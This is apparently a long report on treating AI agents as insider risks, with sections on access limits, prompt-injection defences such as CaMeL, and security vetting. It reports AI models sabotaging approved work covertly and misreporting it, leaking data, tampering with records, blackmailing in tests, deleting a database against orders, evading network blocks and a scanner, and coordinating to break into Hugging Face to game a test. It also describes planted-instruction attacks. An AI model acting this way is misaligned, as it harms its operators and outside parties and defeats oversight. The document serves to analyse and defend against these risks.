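Anthropic has since fixed the original problem, at least on its own test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, meaning it never resorts to blackmail.

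A perfect score on a misbehaviour test is less reassuring if the developer has trained the model on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. They also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

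In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for such situations using newer models and new fictional workplaces. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent's message history shows that it has already objected, and that the project leader has overruled it and restricted where it may post.

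Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one transcript, it secretly disabled the change the team had approved and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the interference only after the project leader asked several direct questions. One other model, Kimi K2.6, interfered covertly in one run, and the remaining ten never did. Open interference was much more common. All 12 models at least occasionally blocked or altered the work without permission, and most of them told the team.

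The secret sabotage more plausibly reflects a goal nobody assigned than the 2025 blackmail did, because the team had told the agent to carry out the experiment and had not told it to protect the other model. However, the researchers had written the earlier objection into the agent's history, so Gemini may partly have been keeping to a role they had given it. Gemini also stated in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspecting a test affected its behavior.

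Another scenario tested whether models would leak information about a misleading safety claim after their managers told them to drop the matter. In 9 of 260 runs across 13 models, the model sent confidential information outside the company. In an earlier version of the scenario, after its own messages were blocked, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her which outside channels she could use and drafted her post. The count of 9 wouldn't include a case like that, because a person sent the message.

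A third scenario put the model on the laptop of a company founder who wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Here the bad intention was the founder's, and the danger was that the agent would obey him. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In other runs, GPT-5.5 overstepped by acting against the founder, warning investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop.

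These rates can't be used to rank the models. The researchers searched for failures and adjusted each scenario against particular models, so a low score may only mean that they hadn't found a version in which that model would fail. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the researchers' formula for error margins, zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 percent.

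### Replit's deleted database and OpenAI's unwanted post

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is limited to a handful of incidents, and companies rarely publish enough detail to establish the cause. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, described one incident on the social network X in July 2025. He was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run code. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

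The agent wrote that it had panicked after a query returned no results. This is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The deletion seems most likely to have been an error, since it did nothing for Lemkin's project and had no other apparent purpose. But the agent also failed to follow a clear instruction to stop, and the access Replit had given it allowed it to delete the data anyway.

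A year later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a case in which the purpose is easier to identify. During limited internal use, staff gave an unreleased model, which can work on one problem for very long periods, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the challenge's own instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI had blocked outside access, and the model spent about an hour finding a way around the block. Earlier models had given up when blocked.

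The text that led the model to GitHub came from outside OpenAI, as in a prompt injection, but its author wrote it to tell human contestants how to enter and did not intend to misuse the model. The model treated his instructions as part of its assignment and used forbidden means to complete that assignment.

Forgetting may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour in line for longer. If the model had forgotten the order to use only Slack, it broke that rule by mistake. But the model also spent an hour getting around the block, which is harder to see as a mistake, whatever it had forgotten.

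OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries credited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge. The incident involved no confidential customer data, but a trade secret disclosed this way could not have been taken back either.

In another case with the same model, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised a credential to get past the scanner and said so in its comments to the user. A human insider who did this would probably hide it. The act was still unauthorized, but the openness suggests that the model had no separate plan to deceive its user.

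OpenAI paused the model's internal use and restored limited access after adding new tests and safeguards. As of July 20, after only a few weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to evade the safeguards.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident the next day. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models internally in July 2026, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says a powerful, unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

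Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack. According to an August 2026 report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had given these agents computing power, tools and a task, which made them insiders at OpenAI. They used that position to reach systems they had no permission to enter. Hugging Face had given them no such trust, so there they were outsiders who broke in. A bank employee who uses the bank's computers to rob a different bank is in the same position.

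Because of this difference, OpenAI could have given the agents fewer tools, examined their reasoning or shut them down, while Hugging Face could only defend its systems as it would against any other hacker. An insider-threat programme at Hugging Face would not have covered the agents, however well it monitored the company's own staff and software.

The agents appear to have carried out the intrusion to raise their score on the test, in pursuit of their assigned goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

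The agents' task was to get a high score, but breaking into another company was not an acceptable way to do it. Because the test was about hacking, though, the incident is weak evidence of how the same models would behave if someone asked them to summarise contracts.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

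Most of what the public knows about those earlier months comes from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done on both companies' networks. It also asked the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but only for July 7 to 13. Their analysis is a useful check on OpenAI's account of the attack and the days before it, but it can't confirm how the behaviour started in May.

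### Do AI models pose the same insider risk as staff?

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that the American government should treat the AI models it uses as potential insider threats. Three of the memorandum's four authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, which gives them an interest in one of its recommendations, more testing. The argument has two premises:

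1. AI models have authorized access to things the government values. They now run on classified military networks, and agents that staff create on the military's GenAI.mil platform can work with its most sensitive unclassified data.
2. AI models can use that access to do harm against their operator's wishes. In research settings, they have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They also make mistakes, which count because the official definition of an insider threat includes unwitting harm.

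From these premises, Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

The first premise is well supported, though some of the evidence is loose. The cited figure of more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users counts the people who use the platform and doesn't show what any model can access. The second premise is also sound as a claim about what models can do. Gemini's secret sabotage and the break-in at Hugging Face both support it.

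The memorandum's two premises imply that models can cause the same types of harm as staff, including leaks, sabotage and theft. That would be enough to support its practical point that rules written for "a person" leave a gap. But neither premise supports the closing section's claim that models have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. A cleaner with a master key and a general with a security clearance both have access and could do harm, but no security officer would call the risks they pose indistinguishable.

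One difference between AI agents and human insiders is motive. Shaw and Sellers explain how employees become dangerous through things like debt, drink and resentment, while Martin and Mercer note that AI systems don't take out grievances on their managers. *Thought Branches* gives reason to doubt that the threat of replacement in Anthropic's experiments worked by making the model fear for its survival, even though the threat looks like a workplace stressor. A security officer who watched models for signs of a grievance might therefore learn nothing, although changing a line in the models' instructions could change their behaviour completely.

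Chu defends the analogy with people differently, arguing that the most dangerous human insiders are those who have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous are those directed by a hostile state. Neither side offers figures, but the known spies fit Martin and Mercer's description better. Ana Montes, for example, understood what the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted and spied for Cuba anyway.

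Accountability also differs. The threat of prison may deter an engineer from stealing designs, but no court can sentence a model. The operator has to answer for the model's actions, as OpenAI did to Hugging Face. But an operator can pause a model and retrain it without its consent, which no employer can do to an employee.

An agency that installs a model with a harmful tendency may have thousands of copies that share it, so in this respect the risk is larger than that of hiring one dishonest analyst. Several hundred agents acted together at Hugging Face. Staff also conspire, but a conspirator has to find people willing to help and risks exposure each time he asks.

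Models are easier to test than people. Martin and Mercer call them "endlessly patient", and Lynch and colleagues could put each one through the same workplace crisis 20 times. Nobody could have tested Montes that way. Chu objects that testing before deployment can never detect an agent whose misalignment appears only in real use, but this is true only because Chu defines such an agent as one that passes every test. Whether any actual model fits that definition is unknown, and Claude still resorted to blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it had identified the scenario as a test.

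Pistillo and colleagues warn that bad behaviour in an artificial test doesn't mean a model will behave the same way in deployment, though they note that occasional anomalies have already occurred in real use. Lynch and colleagues mention one in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Such cases show that harmful behaviour can occur outside a scripted scenario, but not how often. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may already be a greater danger to national security than staff because insider programmes don't yet cover models. Supporting that comparison would also require some estimate of how often each would do harm, which they don't give.

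## Limiting what one trusted party can do

A company can limit the damage an insider can do without knowing who the insider is. If a support agent can open only the records of customers who have contacted him, he can't open other customers' records even if he has been bribed or is working under a false name. The same limit works on a program that follows planted instructions. The company also doesn't need to know the insider's motive, which was hard to establish in Linwei Ding's case even after a trial.

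### Four kinds of limit

Least privilege restricts what each party can reach. If Coinbase had capped each support agent at 60 records a day, two bribed agents would have needed more than two years to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers. The cap would probably have protected most of those customers, though it wouldn't have prevented the theft.

Permissions can be set to expire. A contractor whose account closes automatically on his last day can't use it if he comes back angry, as many of the saboteurs in Keeney's study did. Expiry also makes a stolen credential less useful. The thief who took Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days. If each token had lasted an hour, he would have had to keep returning to Drift's systems for new ones, risking discovery each time.

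Network segmentation divides a network into parts and checks traffic between them, so a hacker who gets into the mail server can't go straight to payroll. This protection fails if the hacker can bypass the checks. OpenAI, for example, tried to keep its test agents off the internet, but they got past the controls and into Hugging Face.

Separation of duties requires at least two parties for a sensitive action. Least privilege makes an organisation depend on the few people who have access, and separation of duties can also correct this weakness. San Francisco had cut the number of people with its network passwords to one, Terry Childs. A sealed copy of the passwords that two officials could open together would have ended the dispute quickly, provided Childs had kept it up to date.

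These limits do little to prevent harm that people can do with the access their jobs require. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while analysing it for the Defense Intelligence Agency, had to read reports about the country to do her job. The agency could have divided the reports more finely among its analysts. That would have reduced what she could betray and helped investigators narrow down the source of a leak, but it would also have made her analysis worse.

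Gardner and colleagues include separation of duties and least privilege among their 22 recommended practices. Their collection of cases can't show how much harm these limits prevent, because it leaves out organisations that restricted access and had no incident.

### How access builds up

Permissions tend to grow because people complain when they lack access but rarely when they have too much. Suppose a clerk who enters payments moves to the team that approves them. Her new manager requests the permissions she needs, and nobody remembers to remove the old ones. She can now enter a payment and approve it herself, even though company policy still requires separation of duties and neither manager has done anything unusual.

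An AI agent can be in the same position on its first day, because the quickest way to set one up is to run it under its user's account, with all of that user's rights. A finance director who wants a summary of one meeting may then have an agent that can read every salary and contract she can. She would use most of those rights rarely and with some judgement, but the agent can use any of them whenever it reads an email from a stranger.

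The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the US National Security Agency and their Canadian, British and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker alter contracts and approve payments. These actions look normal in the logs because the trusted agent carried them out.

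A permission that was reasonable in January may not be in June, but a system that checks it once and stores the result will keep granting access. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions at each request. Regular reviews of staff access serve the same purpose for people, though a manager with 200 permissions to review and little time may approve them all without checking each one.

### Two-party approval and shared mistakes

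Suppose a company requires two approvals before anyone can delete a customer archive, and each approver mistakenly approves one in 1,000 harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve a harmful request is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose both approvers are copies of the same AI model, and when the first makes a mistake, the second makes it too about half the time. The chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000. The second copy only halves the risk, and the company is 500 times more likely to lose the archive than if the approvers failed independently.

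The chance that both approvers fail is the first approver's error rate multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. In the table, the first approver's error rate is always one in 1,000.

| Chance that the second approver fails when the first has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
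| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Making the approvers different from each other may therefore help more than making each one more accurate. A company could use models from two developers, or give the second approver different evidence, such as the original files instead of the first approver's summary. Using different developers doesn't guarantee independence, though, since all 16 models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments leaked documents in at least some runs.

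An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for requests that both approvers will accept. A wording that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive another, so the 50 percent in the example could be too low for a deliberate attack. People share mistakes too. Two clerks with the same training may both trust a familiar colleague, and the second may sign because the first already has.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Adding a person probably helps more than adding another agent, because people and language models are likely to miss different things.

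### An agent's request, step by step

Suppose Maria, an accounts clerk, asks an AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,000. A well-designed system might handle the request like this:

1. The agent proves its own identity. It signs the request with a private key that belongs to it alone, and the system refuses any key that isn't on the company's list of approved agents.
2. The agent presents its delegated authority, a signed record that Maria asked it to pay this invoice. It may do only what both of them have permission to do, so a junior employee can't turn it into a confused deputy by borrowing its wider access.
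3. The system issues a token for this task. The token permits one payment of up to $4,000 to one supplier and expires after ten minutes.
4. A policy server compares the request with the company's current rules, such as whether the supplier is on the approved list and whether the company has already paid the invoice. It does this again for every further action.
5. The system holds the payment until a second clerk approves it, because the bank may be unable to reverse it. The company decides in advance which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in this.
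6. The system writes a log entry naming the agent, the model it was running, Maria, the second clerk and the result. The agent can't edit the log.

If the invoice contains planted text telling the agent to pay a different account, steps 1 and 2 won't help, because the agent is genuine and Maria did ask it to pay. The token would block the payment only if the company took the supplier's account number from its own records. If the agent copied the number from the invoice, the token would authorize a payment to the thief.

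Step 4 follows an approach called zero trust, in which a system checks each request where it arrives, even one from inside the company's own network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out this approach for company networks in general, in a publication that the allied agencies also draw on. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) argue that the established identity standards don't quite fit agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on the model and standing instructions it is running at that moment. Someone could replace either one without changing the agent's key, and the agent would still pass step 1.

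Nguyen and Husain's system therefore also checks, before the agent runs, that its model, its standing instructions and an approved tool match the approved versions. They tested the system in a simulation, with a panel of AI models judging the results. When an attacker substituted a different model, the full system always stopped the attack, while the undefended system never did. Across the 11 kinds of attack that they could compare consistently, the share stopped rose from 40 percent without defences to 80 percent with them. The 40 percent is partly due to some models refusing to carry out the attacks. The identity and configuration checks don't cover instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, which Nguyen and Husain treat as a separate problem.

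All this checking took about 174 microseconds per request, less than a thousandth of a second. Almost all the delay in Maria's payment would come from waiting for the second clerk.

### CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

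Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a colleague. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised, and sends the summary to the colleague. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

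If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's passwords to a stranger, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the program contains no step for forwarding passwords. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

Planted text can still corrupt the summary, and it could change the recipient if the program takes the address from the notes. CaMeL deals with this through security policies, which the interpreter checks before it uses a tool. A policy might, for example, forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it. People have to write these policies, and this protection depends on how well they do it.

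Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any such policies to measure the effect of separating instructions from data. They used teams of agents in which one agent assigns tasks to others, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL, so the test is not fully independent.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL on each agent |
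|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL, about nine in all, exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted data, but included them in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

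Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules correctly, so securing agents one at a time doesn't secure the team. To fix this, the researchers gave agents separate channels for instructions and data and made the interpreter reject any instruction containing text from a tool, after which no attack succeeded.

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Some loss is unavoidable because the planning model has to write its program before the data has been read. It can't plan for "do whatever is on the to-do list in this email", because the steps depend on the list's contents.

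For GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a substantial drawback and prevented no attacks in the test, because none of the 949 attempts succeeded without it. That result doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is safe without CaMeL. By the researchers' margin of error, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 percent, which could still let a persistent attacker through. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, while a real attacker would adapt.

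*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how much test results depend on the choice of attacks. Without a defence, no attack succeeded on a selection of existing test cases, because the underlying model was recent, but 17.5 percent succeeded on newly generated cases. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 percent, the lowest of any defence tested, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5 percent of attacks through and kept task completion at 90 percent. The sample was probably small. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, as it would be with 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5 percent may be a single attack.

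Estimates of how much utility similar designs lose vary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only "a modest loss in utility" for FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data by origin. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper mostly from Microsoft, puts the loss for FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30 percent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that a system that enforces limits on delegated authority lowered utility by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that no defence it tested was highly trustworthy, highly useful and fast at once.

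CaMeL seems most worthwhile for predictable tasks where a single successful attack would be disastrous, such as paying invoices. A company whose agents mostly answer open-ended questions about incoming mail might reasonably use a filter instead, despite its higher failure rate, and give those agents less access.

### What the allied agencies recommend

In guidance that CISA (2026) announced on May 1, the agencies mainly advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend that an organisation start with few permissions, add more as the agent proves reliable, and keep a way to undo the agent's changes. Until standards mature, they would prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

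Several recommendations apply the four limits to software:

- Give each agent its own identity and keys, and replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete.
- Divide work among agents with different roles, such as one that reads data and another that acts on it.
- Prevent agents from changing their own permissions, or passing them to other agents without a record and an expiry date.
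- Put high-risk agents in separate parts of the network, where they can't alter the logs.
- Require a person's approval for actions that are costly to get wrong, including deleting important records and sending data out of the network.

This advice is sensible, and most of it adapts rules that organisations already apply to staff. But the agencies support it with invented scenarios and give no measurements of how much any step helps. They also say that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, where many tasks are risky and sensitive. An operator there can hardly follow both the detailed advice on high-impact actions and the general advice not to use agents for such work.

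A minor incident that August shows why the agencies care about irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't undo the removal. Requiring the assistant to ask its user first might have prevented this. A booking system that didn't let one customer's software change another customer's place might also have prevented it, and that limit would have worked even if the user had wanted to jump the queue.

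### What the limits cost

Restrictions slow people down, and approvals slow them down most. Having one employee watch another roughly doubles the labour for a task. A second approval takes less time, but the work stops if the approver is unavailable.

Another problem is "confirmation fatigue," Kolluri and colleagues' term for how people who see many security prompts start approving them without much thought. A clerk who has approved 500 harmless payments this month has little reason to read the 501st closely. The one-in-1,000 error rate in the earlier example will therefore probably rise if the company asks for approval too often.

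One remedy is for an agent to request approval only when a rule can't settle whether to allow an action. Kolluri and colleagues ran agents using OpenAI's o3-mini model on a standard set of tests and counted the approvals needed for the tasks they completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. FIDES, which asked only when an action broke a rule about untrusted data, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of the tasks. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent of the tasks and FIDES 50.1 percent. The researchers' own design, PRUDENTIA, which gives the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them where possible, reached 59.1 percent.

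The 30 percent figure for lost usefulness compares a restricted agent that gets no human help with an unrestricted one acting freely. A bank would never let the unrestricted agent move money without approval, so the restricted agent might save it work. But the researchers assumed that a human approver would stop every harmful action, and their figures don't show how often a tired approver would let one through.

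PRUDENTIA can also ask its user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. This reduces fatigue, but if one of the tasks is a planted instruction and the user doesn't notice it, the endorsement removes the protection that would have stopped it.

People also work around limits that get in their way. An employee who can't share a folder may email the files, and a team that waits two days for access may share one colleague's password, so that the log records the wrong person. The control then slows work without protecting it. Official exceptions can have a similar effect, as with the ChatGPT uploads by CISA's acting director. A strict rule with a fast, recorded way to request more access may be safer than a stricter rule that people evade.

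The people who run the controls can also abuse them. The administrator of the policy server in Maria's example could add a false supplier to the approved list, and whoever issues keys to agents could create an agent that nobody else knows about. Companies can reduce the number of such people by replacing routine administration with programs that several engineers have reviewed, and by keeping emergency passwords in a store that alerts other staff when anyone opens it. A few people will still need broad access when the automated system breaks. For these people, companies have to rely more on careful selection and on close monitoring, which Gardner and colleagues separately recommend for privileged users.

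## Vetting before access and review after it

Vetting means checking whether a party is trustworthy before granting access, and again while the access lasts. Limits on access can't replace it, because someone has to hold the emergency passwords, and the organisation has to decide whether to trust a particular person with them. It usually has only that person's past to go on.

### How the US government decides on a clearance

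A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see classified information. *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, distinguishes it from decisions about whether a person is fit for government work and whether they may use an agency's systems or buildings.

The applicant first completes a long questionnaire. Investigators may then look into the applicant's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any criminal conduct, and interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, as a former CIA executive explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The CIA also gives applicants a polygraph test.

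Investigators collect facts, and an adjudicator weighs them. Since 2017, adjudicators across the government have used the same 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can offset it. For example, a large unpaid debt counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and she is paying it off.

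The adjudicator then makes what the guidelines call a whole-person judgement, weighing how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was at the time, whether it is likely to happen again and whether someone could use it for blackmail. There is no formula, so two adjudicators could reasonably disagree about the same file. Because any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, a refusal is not a finding of disloyalty.

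Homeland Security News Wire cites an average of 206 days for the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Leaving out the slowest tenth lowers the average considerably. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), investigations for new high-risk positions recently averaged 67 days without the slowest tenth and 82 days with it, which implies that the slowest tenth averaged more than 200 days. Those are probably often the cases in which investigators had something to look into.

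Agencies that can't wait for an investigation may grant interim access, which is reasonable if the investigation follows. MS Now reported, according to Homeland Security News Wire, that one of President Trump's closest aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, which she had repeatedly declined to begin. She has since received a clearance.

### Why a check at entry misses people who turn later

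Most known insiders turned after they joined. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about three years into his job, so a background check when Google hired him could not have found the theft. At best, such a check finds problems, such as debt or heavy drinking, that are weakly linked to later theft, because many people have these problems and few of them become spies.

The United States traditionally repeated background investigations every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret. Someone with Top Secret access who ran up gambling debts a year after a review could therefore keep that access for another four years before the next one.

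Continuous vetting replaces these reviews with automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and other public records. If a check finds something such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, the system alerts the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations. Staff there decide whether the alert concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. If so, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator applies the 13 guidelines again.

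One source of alerts is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps an employee's fingerprints on file and notifies the employer if police later arrest the employee. In February, DCSA (2026) began extending it from a pilot group to the wider population of contractors.

Continuous vetting can find only what appears in the records it checks. Ding's copying left traces on Google's network but would not have appeared in credit records. Ana Montes took little money from Cuba and had no arrest to report, so both kinds of review would probably have missed her.

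### The state of Trusted Workforce 2.0

The change to continuous vetting is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that the interagency Performance Accountability Council began in 2018. Agencies enrolled people in national security positions first, and the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) describes that group as fully enrolled by January 2025.

Periodic reinvestigation has almost disappeared. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 and 73 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering them, with a few exceptions. According to Jones in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, DCSA made the change for contractors in guidance it published in May. An older executive order still requires reinvestigations, but the government treats enrolment in continuous vetting as compliance.

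The rest of the workforce is well behind. By the end of June, agencies had enrolled 78 percent of everyone the reform covers. They had enrolled 54 percent of people in "non-sensitive public trust" positions, who don't need a clearance but hold jobs where misconduct could do real damage, up from 27 percent nine months earlier. Agencies were supposed to finish enrolling that group in September 2025. The Performance Accountability Council now expects agencies to be mostly done by the end of 2026, and to enrol the remaining low-risk employees by September 2028. It rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades.

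After cuts to the federal workforce, the council asked agencies to recount their public trust employees, and it expects a lower total. Part of any further rise in the percentage enrolled may therefore come from the smaller total rather than new enrollments.

Enrolment also shows only that the checks are running, not how many alerts are useful or what happens to them. DCSA's backlog of investigations grew from about 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because of follow-up work on alerts. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors have complained of getting too little information, and that DCSA is collecting more data on how it handles and resolves alerts. Those data matter because a check that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms.

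### The base-rate problem

Suppose an organisation tests N people, and a fraction p of them (the base rate) are spies. The test flags a fraction s of the spies (the detection rate) and a fraction f of everyone else (the false-alarm rate).

There are pN spies, so the test flags psN of them. There are (1 − p)N other people, and it flags (1 − p)fN of those. The share of flagged people who really are spies is the number of flagged spies divided by the number of flagged people. N cancels out, which leaves:

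ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When spies are rare, p is tiny and 1 − p is nearly 1. False alarms then far outnumber real ones unless f is also tiny.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector screening at the US Department of Energy, gives the best-known example. The example assumes 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. Examiners can set the test either to catch most of the spies or to avoid flagging most of the loyal staff.

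| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Detection rate (s) | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 16% | 0.39% |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% (8 of 1,606) | 4.9% (2 of 41) |

The formula gives the same answer. For the sensitive setting, the probability that someone who fails the test is disloyal is 0.001 × 0.8 divided by (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16), or about 0.005. Roughly 200 of every 201 people who fail are therefore loyal.

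The council's false-alarm rates also fit the accuracy index it assumed, 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90 percent of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, that index implies false-alarm rates of about 17 percent and 0.4 percent, close to those in the table.

At the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time. At the sensitive setting, half of the people who fail would be spies only if the false-alarm rate fell from 16 percent to 0.08 percent, or eight of the 9,990 loyal employees.

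Doctors deal with this problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph would help a little. If the errors were independent, a repeat at the sensitive setting would leave about six spies among the 262 people still flagged, or 2.4 percent. But someone whose heart races because she fears a false accusation will probably be just as nervous the next day, so the improvement would be smaller.

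The council's example also favors the polygraph in other ways. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the subject knew exactly what the question referred to. An honest employee who once said too much at dinner can easily answer "Did you take the file home yesterday?" but may worry when asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A trained spy may also be able to control the responses that the machine measures.

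The council did think that polygraph screening could deter some people and prompt others to confess, if they believe the test works. It advised agencies that use polygraphs to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

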